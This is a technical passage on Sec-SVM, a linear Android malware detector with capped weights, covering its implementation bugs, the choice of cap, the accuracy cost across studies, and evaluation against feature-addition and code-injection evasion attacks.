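|---|---|---|
| `ub`, `lb` | Upper and lower limits on the weights | No limit |
| `idx_ub`, `idx_lb` | Features to which each limit applies | All |
| `eta` | Controls the step sizes that training tries | 0.5 |
| `max_it` | Maximum number of steps | 10,000 |
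| `eps` | Change in the objective below which training stops | 0.0001 |

The default limits do not cap the weights. The index settings allow the scheme above, with a lower limit for every feature and an upper limit only for removable ones. Setting a different upper limit for each of three groups would require changes to the code.

Biggio and Melis, in *CClassifierSecSVM*, the source code of the class, depart from the published algorithm in several ways. They start all the weights at zero and use the whole training set at every step, which makes each step slower but removes the randomness. Other differences look like mistakes and can spoil the training:

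- **Step size.** The code stores `eps` and `eta` in the same variable, so the default `eps` of 0.0001 replaces the `eta` of 0.5. Training is supposed to try a large step and then smaller ones, in proportion to `eta` to the power 0, 10, 20 and so on. With `eta` at 0.0001, every step after the largest is too small to matter.
- **Failed steps.** If a step doesn't lower the objective, the code tries the next one without undoing it.
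- **Stopping.** If training reaches `max_it`, it ends without a warning.
- **Class weights.** The option to balance the two classes changes the objective but not the gradient, so training doesn't move in the direction that the balanced objective requires.

The first two problems can combine badly. With 30,000 training apps, the first step size is 1/√30,000, or about 0.006. At the start every app has a nonzero loss, so with C = 1, a feature found in 1,000 more benign than malicious apps gets a weight of about −5.8. The lower limit on weights corrects that immediately, but the bias has no limit. If 4% of the apps are malicious, the bias jumps to about −160, and training then has to bring it back while the steps get smaller.

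A separate code repository, *Android Malware Detectors*, has complete versions of Drebin and Sec-SVM, along with a base class for training other classifiers on Drebin's features. The European project ELSA uses these detectors as baselines in its benchmarks.

### A single-layer network in PyTorch

Pierazzi and colleagues wrote their own version of the classifier in PyTorch, a neural network library, to have full control over training. A network with a single layer and one output computes w·x + b, so it can stand in for a linear SVM. After each training step, they clipped every weight to between −k and k.

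They tried two optimisation methods, 5 to 100 passes through the data, batches of 1 to 4,096 apps and step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001. Plain stochastic gradient descent worked best, with 75 passes, batches of 1,024 and a step size of 0.0001. They searched for k only after choosing these settings.

Pierazzi and colleagues' test set contained 5,952 malicious apps, of which the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. They attribute the loss of accuracy partly to the cap and partly to minor convergence problems. They trained the ordinary SVM with LIBLINEAR, a specialised solver that converges better than the network they used for Sec-SVM. The two classifiers therefore differed in both cap and solver, so the 1,222 extra misses don't measure the effect of the cap alone. Demontis and colleagues confirmed that the implementation was correct, but that doesn't show how much each difference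 contributed.

### Finding out what went wrong

A designer can separate these effects by running the capped training code with the cap removed. The result should match an ordinary SVM from a specialised solver, given the same features, C and loss function. The scikit-learn interface to LIBLINEAR that Pierazzi and colleagues used squares the hinge loss by default, so the designer may need to change that setting. Any gap between the two results is a training problem. Any further drop in performance when the cap is restored is due to the cap itself, provided that the capped run has also converged.

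The objective value can be used for two more checks on convergence. Because the problem is convex, runs from different starting points should end at nearly the same value. Tightening the cap also can't lower the minimum, since a looser cap allows every set of weights that a tighter one does. If a run with a cap of 0.5 ends with a lower objective than a run with a cap of 1, the run with the looser cap hasn't converged. A stable objective is weaker evidence of convergence, because when the step size shrinks on a schedule, the objective eventually stops changing whether or not training has found the minimum.

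A cap that is too loose is easier to spot. If no weight is at a limit after training has converged, the cap had no effect and the detector is an ordinary SVM. For the SVM of Demontis and colleagues, whose largest weight averaged about 2.5, limits of −3 and 3 would typically have changed nothing. Accuracy would still look excellent, so the designer has to check the weights. Counting the weights at each limit separately is useful because a detector can have many at the upper limit and none at the lower one, which leaves it with no extra protection against added features.

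At the other extreme, nearly all the weights end up at a limit. With limits of −0.1 and 0.5, such a detector simply counts features:

score ≈ 0.5 × (number of malware features) − 0.1 × (number of benign features) + b

When the weights are at their limits, a feature that barely separates the classes counts as much as one that separates them well. This can be acceptable, since equal weights make evasion harder, and Sec-SVM still detected most malware with nearly equal weights. It becomes a problem if the hinge loss on the training apps is also much higher than without the cap, because many malicious apps then have scores near or below zero. The designer can loosen the limits, but should check C first. C multiplies the sum that determines each weight, so a high C can push weights to limits they wouldn't reach with a lower C.

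## Choosing the cap and counting the accuracy given up

Training finds the best weights within the limits, but the designer has to choose the limits. The training objective can't guide that choice, because loosening the limits never makes the objective worse. Accuracy on held-out apps may not help much either. Herzog and colleagues tried caps from 0.125 to 8 with C at 0.1, 1 and 10, and found that limits of ±0.5 with C = 1 came within 0.001 of the best F1 score. When accuracy differs that little, the designer needs to measure security or decide how much accuracy to give up.

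### Trading detection against security

Demontis and colleagues choose the pair of limits with the highest value of

A + λS

A is the detection rate at 1% false positives without an attack. S is the detection rate under a simulated attack, averaged over limits of 1, 2, and so on up to M changed features per malicious app. The attacker has perfect knowledge and can add any feature or remove features from the bytecode. Computing S takes little compute, since the best attack on a linear detector is easy to find. The constant λ sets how much of A the designer will give up for a gain in S.

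They tried all nine pairings of an upper limit of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 with a lower limit of −0.1, −0.5 or −1, keeping C at 1. They compared the pairs by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training apps into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

Demontis and colleagues set λ to 0.01 so as not to give up more accuracy than necessary. At that value S is little more than a tie-breaker. It lies between 0 and 1, so λS can't exceed 0.01, and the chosen pair can't fall more than one percentage point below the most accurate pair in cross-validation. A different λ can change the choice, as in this example with invented detection rates:

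| Upper and lower limits | A | S | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 95.0% | 30% | **95.03** | 95.30 | 110.0 |
| 0.5 and −0.1 | 94.8% | 55% | 94.86 | **95.35** | 122.3 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 90.0% | 70% | 90.07 | 90.70 | **125.0** |

The limits of 0.5 and −0.1 are the best choice for any λ between 0.008 and 0.32. Above 0.32, the tightest limits are better because their 15-point gain in security outweighs the 4.8-point loss in detection.

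At λ = 0.01, the winning margin in the example is only 0.05 points. About 1,300 of the 30,000 training apps in each of Demontis and colleagues' runs were malicious, so a single malicious app changes A by 0.08 points. A margin this small could therefore be due to chance, and it would be worth repeating the cross-validation with different splits to see whether the same pair wins.

A sensible M is roughly the number of changes that the designer thinks an attacker could make to a working app. If M is so large that every detector fails long before the attacker reaches it, S is close to zero for all the pairs and hardly distinguishes them.

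The tuning produced an upper limit larger in magnitude than the lower one, and the largest weight averaged about 0.5. If all ten runs chose the same pair of limits, the only pair on the grid that fits both results is 0.5 and −0.1. The bias probably explains why the upper limit is larger. A negative bias can give benign apps a score of −1 without any negative weights, but malicious apps then need positive weights to raise their score from −1 to 1. A tight lower limit should therefore reduce accuracy less than a tight upper limit.

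### Tightening the cap until accuracy falls too far

Pierazzi and colleagues started with the cap at the largest weight of the uncapped detector and lowered it until the weights looked about as even as those in the 2017 paper. They had decided in advance to accept at most a 2% loss of accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so a perfect detector has an area of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

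The main text of their paper gives the resulting cap as 0.25, but the appendix gives 0.2. The discrepancy is small in practice. By the bound f(x) / M, an app that scores exactly 1 needs at least five changes to evade detection with a cap of 0.25, and at least six with a cap of 0.2.

This procedure is quick because it needs no simulated attack, but it doesn't check whether tightening the cap makes evasion harder. The scores of malware might shrink almost as fast as the cap. Matching the weights of an earlier detector doesn't show that evasion is harder either, because that detector had different training apps and features.

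For the same reason, a cap of 0.25 in one study isn't necessarily stricter than a cap of 0.5 in another. The training code also matters, because some programs average the hinge loss over the n training apps instead of summing it, which has the same effect as dividing C by n. The weights are then much smaller, and a cap of 0.5 might never affect them.

A designer could combine the two approaches by setting the largest acceptable loss of detection, at the false positive rate the detector will have in use, and then choosing the limits with the highest S within that loss. In the table above, a maximum loss of 1 point gives limits of 0.5 and −0.1, and a maximum loss of 5 points gives 0.1 and −0.1. An operator can probably judge an acceptable loss of detection more easily than a value of λ.

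### What the cap cost in three studies

Sec-SVM lost little accuracy in 2017, when Demontis and colleagues tested their detectors on the roughly 67,000 apps left over in each run. At a 1% false positive rate, the averaged SVMs detected over 96% of the malware, the ordinary SVM detected slightly less, and Sec-SVM slightly less again. The averaged SVMs also came first when the researchers replaced the test malware with about 1,500 samples from two other collections, although some of those samples were also in the original data.

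The loss of accuracy looked much larger in Pierazzi and colleagues' 2020 test. Based on the counts given earlier, the ordinary SVM caught 89.5% of the malware and Sec-SVM caught 69.0%. The researchers split their 170,000 apps at random, with two-thirds for training, so changes in apps over time can't explain the gap.

The most recent comparison is in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on seven Android malware detectors. Sec-SVM, trained with weights limited to ±0.5 and C = 1, had an F1 score of 78.7% in the first month of testing, on apps newer than the training data. The ordinary SVM scored 81.7%. Sec-SVM ranked sixth of the seven detectors, whose scores ranged from 76.8% to 83.3%. The cap therefore lowered F1 by 3 points, less than half of the 6.5-point gap between the best and worst detectors.

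| | Demontis and colleagues | Pierazzi and colleagues | McFadden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware among the apps | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Antivirus detections that make an app malware | 5 or more | 4 or more | 2 or more |
| Test apps | Random split | Random split | First month of testing |
| Measure | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at a threshold of zero | F1 |
| Ordinary SVM | Near 96% | 89.5% | 81.7% |
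| Sec-SVM | Slightly lower | 69.0% | 78.7% |

The levels in this table are not comparable across studies. An app that only two scanners flag is probably harder to recognise than one that five flag, and McFadden and colleagues' detectors missed far fewer malicious apps when the requirement was raised from two scanners to four. The difference between the two detectors within each study is more informative, but it depends on the measure used.

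As a formula, the F1 score introduced earlier is

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

An operator would care whether a drop in F1 came from missed malware or from false alarms, but can't tell from F1 alone. If 90% of each detector's alarms were correct, F1 scores of 81.7% for the ordinary SVM and 78.7% for Sec-SVM would mean that they caught 75% and 70% of the malware, respectively. If both caught 75% of the malware, the same scores would mean that about 90% of the ordinary SVM's alarms and 83% of Sec-SVM's were correct.

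Some of the three points may also come from the training software. McFadden and colleagues trained the ordinary SVM with scikit-learn's specialised solver and Sec-SVM with gradient descent, so the two classifiers differed in more than the cap, as they did in 2020.

### How a small loss of area can hide a large loss of detection

Pierazzi and colleagues allowed the area under the ROC curve to fall by only 2%, yet Sec-SVM caught 20 points less malware. These figures are compatible because the area counts every false positive rate from 0% to 100% equally, while a usable detector has to work at the far left of the curve. The stretch below 1% makes up a hundredth of its width. If detection fell by 20 points over that whole stretch and nowhere else, the area would fall by

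0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002

which is a tenth of the permitted loss. In principle, a detector could catch no malware at all until the false positive rate reached 2% and still pass the test. A designer who uses a rule of this kind should apply it to the detection rate at the intended false positive rate, or to the area under the relevant stretch of the curve.

The area also doesn't depend on the threshold. Subtracting 0.3 from every app's score leaves the apps in the same order, so the area stays the same. But any malicious app that scored between 0 and 0.3 falls below zero, and a detector with its threshold at zero misses it. Pierazzi and colleagues counted detections at a threshold of zero, so part of the 20-point gap may come from a shift like this. A lower threshold would then recover some of the missed malware but also produce more false positives.

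Poor convergence, which they blame for part of the lost accuracy, could produce such a shift. If training stops before the bias has settled, the detector may rank apps well but have its threshold in the wrong place. Poor convergence can also leave the weights wrong, in which case moving the threshold doesn't help.

The two counts can't separate these causes. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on held-out benign apps and then count the detections again. Any part of the gap that disappears was due to the threshold, and the rest comes from the cap or the training. Training the same code without the cap, as described in the previous section, can separate those two.

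Demontis and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1% and lost little accuracy. This suggests that the cap caused only part of the drop Pierazzi and colleagues reported in 2020. The evidence is limited, though, because Pierazzi and colleagues used a tighter upper limit and newer apps, and the right cap for one collection of apps may be too tight for another.

### Choosing the operating threshold

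To set the threshold for 1% false positives, the designer scores a set of benign apps not used in training and picks the value that 1% of them reach. The set has to be large because even with 5,000 benign apps, only 50 reach the threshold, and by chance the true false positive rate could easily be from 0.7% to 1.3%. Ordinary and capped detectors need separate thresholds because their scores are on different scales.

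Whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough depends on how common malware is. The table below shows the expected results of scanning 10,000 apps with a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of malware and flags 1% of benign apps.

| Malware among the apps | Malicious apps caught | Benign apps flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
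| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Studies in which 10% of the apps are malicious therefore cover a fairly favorable case. If a cap reduced detection from 90% to 69% there, 88% of the alarms would still be correct, and F1 would fall from 90% to 78%. In a collection with much less malware, most alarms would be false with or without the cap, so the operator might need a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. The loss of detection measured at a 1% false positive rate may not hold at that lower rate.

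Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues excluded any detector that flagged more than 1% of benign apps from their competition, because false alarms annoy users, slow the system down and can block apps for no reason. Sec-SVM met this limit, flagging 0.44% of the benign apps and catching 75.4% of the unmodified malware, which was newer than its training data. The researchers also trained an unprotected neural network, which caught the same share of malware and flagged 0.38% of the benign apps. Sec-SVM used less than half of the 1% allowance, so it could probably have caught more malware with a lower threshold.

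The threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which presents an Android malware detection pipeline, attributes a significant share of the difference between its naive and optimised versions to thresholds alone. The pipeline has separate thresholds for labelling an app as malware and as benign, and defers apps that meet neither. Raising the malware threshold makes a larger share of alarms correct but lets more malware through.

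In a capped detector, the threshold also affects how hard the detector is to evade. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 leaves every detected app 0.5 further above it. If the lower limit on the weights is −0.1, each added feature lowers an app's score by at most 0.1, so an attacker who can only add features has to add at least five more. A lower threshold improves both detection and security but causes more false alarms. Comparing a capped detector with an uncapped one can therefore be misleading unless both have the same false positive rate.

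### Costs that accuracy figures leave out

Storing a capped detector's many nonzero weights is hardly a problem with 10,000 features. With all 1,461,078 features in the competition's training data, the weights would take up 5.8 megabytes at four bytes each, about twenty times the size of the model that Drebin sends to phones. Pierazzi and colleagues selected features first because PyTorch didn't support storage that skips zeros.

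Drebin's explanations also get longer under a cap. In an example from *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), a short list of features was enough to show that a malicious app contacted a suspicious address and communicated by text message. This works because a few features dominate the score. In Herzog and colleagues' data, the median app has 199 strings, and feature selection typically keeps a little over a quarter of an app's strings, which leaves roughly 56. If all 56 had weights of the same size, the top ten would account for 18% of the total contribution, compared with 67% for the malicious app in SecML's tutorial. Covering two-thirds of the total would take nearly 40 features.

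Restricting the detector to manifest features also lowers the detection rate, separately from the effect of the cap. The manifest-only version of Sec-SVM mentioned in the previous section detected significantly less malware than the full version, although its largest weight was about the same.

A possible reason is that 8,904 of its 10,000 features were names of app components, compared with 2,542 in the full version. A component name can identify a known malware family or a shared library, but it reveals little about a new app whose developer chose different names. The version also lacked API calls and network addresses, which show more directly what an app does. The gain in security is doubtful too, because attackers can rename many components.

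## Testing the detector against a rising number of feature changes

A security curve plots the detection rate at 1% false positives against the maximum number of features an attacker can change in each malicious app. To draw one, a tester first sets the threshold using unmodified apps. A simulated attacker then changes up to K features of every malicious test app, and the tester counts how many apps still reach the threshold. Repeating this for larger values of K gives the rest of the curve. The threshold and the benign apps stay the same, so the false positive rate stays at 1%.

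The curve starts at the detection rate on unmodified malware. Its height at K changes is the share of malware that needs more than K changes to evade detection. If detection falls to 60% after two changes, 40% of the malware escapes with two changes or fewer, including any that the detector missed without changes.

SecML's tutorial takes about a minute to plot the detection rate of an ordinary SVM with more than a million features as the limit on added features rises from 0 to 28 in steps of 4. The detection threshold is set for 2% false positives. Half the malware evades detection with fewer than ten added features. The test covers only ten malicious apps, so each one changes the detection rate by ten percentage points, and the test is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement.

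### Finding the worst case by ranking

A linear detector is easier to test than most nonlinear ones because each feature change lowers the score by a fixed amount, so the largest drop that K changes can cause is the sum of the K largest drops available. For most nonlinear detectors, a tester has to search for a strong attack and can't be sure of having found the strongest.

Demontis and colleagues find these changes by sorting the features by the size of their weights, largest first, and going down the list for each malicious app:

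- If the app has the feature, its weight is positive and it isn't from the manifest, remove it.
- If the app lacks the feature and its weight is negative, add it.
- Otherwise, leave it alone.

The attack stops after K changes. No other K permitted changes would lower the score more, because replacing a chosen change with one further down the list never increases the total drop. The best K + 1 changes are the best K plus the next one on the list, so a single pass gives an app's score for every value of K.

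Suppose a toy detector has six features, a bias of −0.5 and a threshold of zero:

| Feature | Weight | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Call that sends texts | 1.2 | Remove |
| Intent filter for phone start-up | 1.0 | None |
| Call that plays music | −0.9 | Add |
| Permission to send texts | 0.8 | None |
| Use of the vibration permission | −0.6 | Add |
| Network address | 0.5 | Remove |

The test set contains five malicious apps:

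| App | Features present | Score | After 1 change | After 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text call, text permission, address | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| B | Text call, text permission | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| C | Text permission, address | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| D | Text call, text permission, address, start-up filter | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| E | Text permission, vibration | −0.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| **Detection rate** | | **80%** | **60%** | **20%** |

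The three points on the curve are 80%, 60% and 20%. The best first change for A, B and D is to remove the text call. C doesn't have that call, so the best change there is to add the music call. The detector misses E even without an attack.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can rank the changes by estimated weights, but the detector's real weights still determine the score. If the attacker wrongly ranks vibration first, the first change lowers A's score to 1.4 instead of 0.8. The curve for perfect knowledge is therefore the lowest possible under the same rules.

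### The 2017 experiment

Demontis and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. In each run, they randomly drew 30,000 apps for training and another 30,000 for the simulated attackers. They tested on the remaining 67,000 or so, about 3,000 of which were malicious.

All three attackers followed the ranking procedure. The attacker with perfect knowledge used the detector's own weights, while the other two estimated them from their 30,000 apps. One of these two trained a copy of the detector, and the other, the mimicry attacker, compared how often features occur in malware and in benign apps.

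When the attacker had perfect knowledge, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after 2 feature changes, and Sec-SVM's did so after 15. That is 7.5 times as many changes, although Demontis and colleagues describe it as about ten times. Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more slowly than the other detectors' when the attacker used a substitute model. The mimicry attack was less effective, as expected, because the attacker knows less.

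The largest weights (about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the averaged SVMs and 0.5 for Sec-SVM) help explain the order of the detectors. The ratio between the ordinary SVM's largest weight and Sec-SVM's is 5, while the ratio in the curves is 7.5, because the largest weight limits only the effect of a single change. The curve also depends on how far malware scores are above the threshold, how quickly the weights shrink further down the list, and which features the attacker can change.

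Random sampling probably made the substitute attack stronger than it would be in practice, because the attacker's apps came from the same collection as the training apps. A real attacker with apps from other markets or years would probably train a less accurate copy of the detector. Demontis and colleagues admit that Sec-SVM's results against attackers with a substitute model or perfect knowledge may be unsatisfying. They recommend retraining often and varying the sources of training data to make the weights harder for attackers to learn.

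### Why the attacks on Sec-SVM removed features

How often the ranking attack changes a feature depends on the feature's place in the list and on how many malicious apps allow the change. If a share p of malicious apps has a feature, the attacker can remove it from at most that share or add it to the remaining 1 − p.

The ordinary SVM gave some of its largest negative weights to features that malware rarely has, so almost any attacker could benefit from adding them. One call was present in only 2.4% of malware, and the attack added it to an average of 90% of samples across different limits on the number of changes. The next four most frequent changes were also additions, each made to 60–66% of samples.

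Because Sec-SVM's upper limit was larger in magnitude than its lower one, the attack removes features with weights at the upper limit before it adds any. All five of the most frequent changes were removals:

| Type of feature removed | Share of malware that has it | Share of samples in which the attack removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Call that looks up the network operator | 46% | 40% |
| Call that requests a system service | 93% | 11% |
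| Call that reads extra network information | 25% | 10% |
| Component of an advertising library | 11% | 5% |
| Network address | 9% | 5% |

The system service call is in nearly all malware, but its weight was only about half that of the network operator call. It came further down the list, so the attack often reached its limit on feature changes before getting to it.

An attacker could evade the ordinary SVM by making much the same few additions to nearly every app. The best changes against Sec-SVM depend on what each app contains, and they involve removing code, which can easily break the app. An attacker who prefers to add features can still reuse one list for many apps, but the list has to be longer because each addition has less effect.

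### Newer apps and up to 100 changes

More recent curves come from the 2025 competition that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues entered. Its organisers include Sotgiu, Pintor and two of Sec-SVM's developers, Demontis and Biggio.

In the track for attacks on feature vectors, entrants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on 1,250 malicious and 5,000 benign apps from 2020 to 2022. The two baseline detectors had these detection rates:

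| Features changed, at most | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 5.4% |

After 25 changes, the ordinary SVM caught 6 of the 1,250 malicious apps and Sec-SVM caught 187. The cap clearly helped, but Sec-SVM had already lost four-fifths of its detections. The first attacked point on this curve is beyond the 2 to 15 changes at which the two detectors differed widely in 2017, so the competition may not have tested the range where the cap helps most.

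The attack was a genetic algorithm, which can be used on any kind of detector. It starts with sets of changes based on the features of benign apps, checks how far each set lowers the score, and then repeatedly combines and alters the most successful sets. It stops when the app evades detection or after a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss the best changes, and the true worst-case detection rates may be lower, but not higher, than those in the table. For these two linear detectors, ranking the changes by weight would have given the exact worst case.

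### Obfuscation without knowledge of the detector

Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the detector by using DexGuard, a commercial obfuscator meant to protect legitimate apps from reverse engineering. They applied seven kinds of obfuscation to the roughly 1,500 malicious apps from two other collections, producing about 10,500 modified apps. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate never fell below 90%. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged SVMs, while the ordinary SVM and the manifest-only version of Sec-SVM usually detected less malware.

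The four basic kinds of obfuscation leave many of Drebin's features in place:

| Obfuscation | What it does | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Gives the app's own classes and methods random names | Small, because names of system calls stay the same |
| String encryption | Hides text in the code until the app runs | Tends to remove network addresses |
| Reflection | Makes calls indirectly | Small, because names of system calls remain readable |
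| Class encryption | Encrypts most of the app's classes | Removes many API calls but leaves the manifest |

The other three combine these techniques. Class encryption had the largest effect of the four basic techniques, but the manifest still contained enough evidence for good detection. The decryption code that DexGuard adds does not help detection, because it uses none of the system calls that Drebin records.

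The result probably overstates how well the detectors would handle obfuscated malware outside their training data, because those two collections partly overlap with the one that supplied that data. It also doesn't extend to heavier obfuscation, such as packers that load all of an app's code while it runs.

### When malware has the same features as benign apps

A detector gives the same score to any two apps with the same features. If an attack makes the features of malware follow the same distribution as those of benign apps, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches only 1% of the malware. This is true for any choice of weights, and for nonlinear detectors that use the same features.

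In the 2017 experiment, the mimicry attack came close to this after many changes. Demontis and colleagues compared the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight sets and found that the modified malware closely resembled benign apps, even though the attack had removed nothing from the manifest. Malware modified with perfect knowledge resembled benign apps less, because the attacker in that case chooses changes for their effect on the score.

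Individual malicious and benign apps can be distinguishable even when the group averages are similar. A trojan that has to keep an unusual combination of permissions may stand out even if it has a normal number of them. But some benign messaging apps need the same permissions as a trojan that sends texts, and enough added features could make the two look alike to the detector.

Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the features themselves and conclude that designers need features that are harder to manipulate. They also argue that so many changes would be difficult to make without breaking the malware or leaving traces, which an attack on feature vectors can't test.

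### Whether evenly spread explanations predict robustness

Simulating attacks on a nonlinear detector can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Melis and colleagues therefore investigated whether a quicker check, based on explanations of the detector's decisions, could predict how hard an app is to hide. An explanation gives each feature a relevance, which is its contribution to the decision. They compared three ways to calculate it:

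- **Gradient** is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For a linear detector, this is the weight.
- **Gradient times input** multiplies that rate by the feature's value, so features that the app lacks have no relevance.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the rate over steps between an empty feature vector and the app's vector, then multiplies it by the feature's value. For a linear detector, the result is the same as gradient times input.

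They measured how evenly each explanation spreads relevance over m features in two ways. One is E, the measure of weight evenness introduced earlier, with relevance in place of weight. The other is

E₁ = 2 / (m − 1) × (m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m))

where F(k) is the share of the total absolute relevance that belongs to the k most relevant features. E₁ is 1 when all the features are equally relevant and 0 when one has all the relevance. For three features with relevances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values of F are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so E₁ is 0.70. E is 1 / (3 × 0.5), or 0.67.

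Robustness was measured by attacking each app under increasing limits on the number of added features and averaging e^(−loss) over those limits. The loss grows as the detector's output moves further towards the wrong answer, so the average is near 1 if the app stays clearly malicious and near 0 if the attack makes it look clearly benign.

The researchers tested five detectors on two collections of apps. The older collection, from the 2017 experiment, had apps from 2010 to 2012. The newer one had 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. In each of five runs, they trained the detectors on 60,000 apps and attacked 1,000 malicious apps using only feature additions. Sec-SVM, typically with weight limits of ±0.25, missed an app only after more than 20 additions on average. The trade-off was slightly lower detection without an attack.

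The table below shows how well E₁, calculated from gradient times input, predicted which apps were more robust. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the apps in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Detector | Older apps | Newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.66 | 0.36 |
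| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| SVM with an RBF kernel (nonlinear) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Melis and colleagues conclude that evenness and robustness are strongly connected, which fits the older apps, but on the newer apps the correlations are modest for all four linear detectors. With E in place of E₁, the correlation for ridge regression on the newer apps was only 0.08. They write that all the correlations on the newer apps were significant at the 0.01 level, but their results table shows weaker significance for several of them.

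The plain gradient could not be used to compare apps under a linear detector, because the weights, and therefore their evenness, are the same for every app. It was misleading for the RBF detector on the newer apps, where the correlation between E₁ and robustness was −0.64.

Two of their examples suggest why evenness can fail. For a sample of FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM had an E₁ of 73%, and an attacker needed at least 31 additions to hide it. For a sample of another family, Plankton, E₁ was only 63%, but hiding it took at least 39 additions. Evenness depends on how an app's evidence is spread but not on how much there is, so doubling every relevance leaves E and E₁ unchanged even though it puts the app further above the threshold. The published percentages imply that the Plankton sample had about 204 features and the FakeInstaller sample about 43, so the Plankton sample may have contained more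 evidence of malware.

Explanations based on gradient times input also leave out the features an app lacks, which are the only ones an attacker limited to additions can use. There is little reason to rely on evenness for a linear detector, since sorting the weights takes very little computation and gives the exact number of feature changes each app needs to evade detection. Evenness is more useful for quickly comparing nonlinear detectors before running a full attack.

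## Testing the detector with working modified apps

A security curve can show that an attacker must change 15 features to evade a detector, but not whether making 15 changes takes more work than making two when the attacker copies in whole blocks of code.

### How one block of code changes the score

Suppose a detector with a lower limit of −0.1 gives a malicious app a score of 1.2. By the bound on the evasion cost, an attacker who can only add features has to add at least 13. The attacker copies in a block of code from a benign app that adds 20 features with weights of −0.1. The block also needs supporting code, which adds 5 side-effect features with weights of +0.1. The score changes by

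20 × (−0.1) + 5 × 0.1 = −1.5

and ends at −0.3, so the detector now classifies the app as benign.

Side-effect features worked against the attacker here. If the app had scored 1.5, the block would have brought it to exactly zero, which still counts as malware, whereas the 20 benign features alone would have hidden it. The effect also depends on what the app contains already, because a feature that is present can't be added again:

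| App before the change, score 1.2 | New features from the block | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the block's features | 20 benign, 5 suspicious | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Has 8 of the benign ones | 12 benign, 5 suspicious | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has all 5 suspicious ones | 20 benign | −2.0 | −0.8 |

Pierazzi and colleagues add that the side effects can differ between apps, because the same code may need different adjustments to fit into each one. They consider it generally infeasible to calculate the exact effect in advance. Side effects can never bring the score below what the best feature-space attack could reach under the same rules, since that attack could have included them.

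Evasion effort can also be measured by the number of blocks the attacker needs. Let D be the largest absolute total of negative weights in any available block. Each block lowers the score by at most D, so the attacker needs more than f(x) / D blocks. The cap applies to each weight, so the limit on D grows with the number of features in a block. With a lower limit of −0.1 per weight, D can reach 2.0 if the largest block has 20 benign features and 5.0 if it has 50.

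A single feature with a weight of −1.3 would have hidden the same app from an uncapped detector. Evading the capped detector takes at least 13 times as many features, but one block is enough to evade either detector.

### An attacker who knows the weights

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked their Sec-SVM and an ordinary SVM with real apps, made by modifying malware from their collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attacker had perfect knowledge of the detectors and could only add code taken from benign apps. The added code never ran, so the malware was supposed to behave as before. To keep the apps inconspicuous, no block of added code could introduce more than one new permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

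In the low-confidence version of the attack, the attacker stopped as soon as the app's score was below zero. In the high-confidence version, the attacker continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps. The results include only malware that the detector had caught before modification.

| Detector | Attack | Apps built without tool errors | Built apps that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
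| Ordinary SVM | Low-confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary SVM | High-confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low-confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High-confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, more than 50 on average, but the extra changes hardly showed in the apps' general statistics. Malware that evaded Sec-SVM tended towards the higher values, though most of it stayed within the normal range for benign apps, and it differed little from malware that evaded the other detector.

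The extra changes didn't take much time either. Choosing what to add took almost none, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Because software makes the changes, it matters little to the attacker whether an app needs 10 feature changes or 50. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes overestimates the protection. Demontis and colleagues had used that measure when they found that evading Sec-SVM took 15 changes instead of 2.

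### What the 100% success rate depends on

The success rate excludes apps that the attack software failed to build. Pierazzi and colleagues justify this by saying that the failures came from bugs in a research prototype, not from any limit on the attack itself. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a capable attacker could do, since such an attacker could fix the bugs.

The failure rate rose from 10.5% in the easiest of the four settings to 26.7% in the hardest, probably because adding more code creates more opportunities for errors. With the software available, the cap made the attack less reliable.

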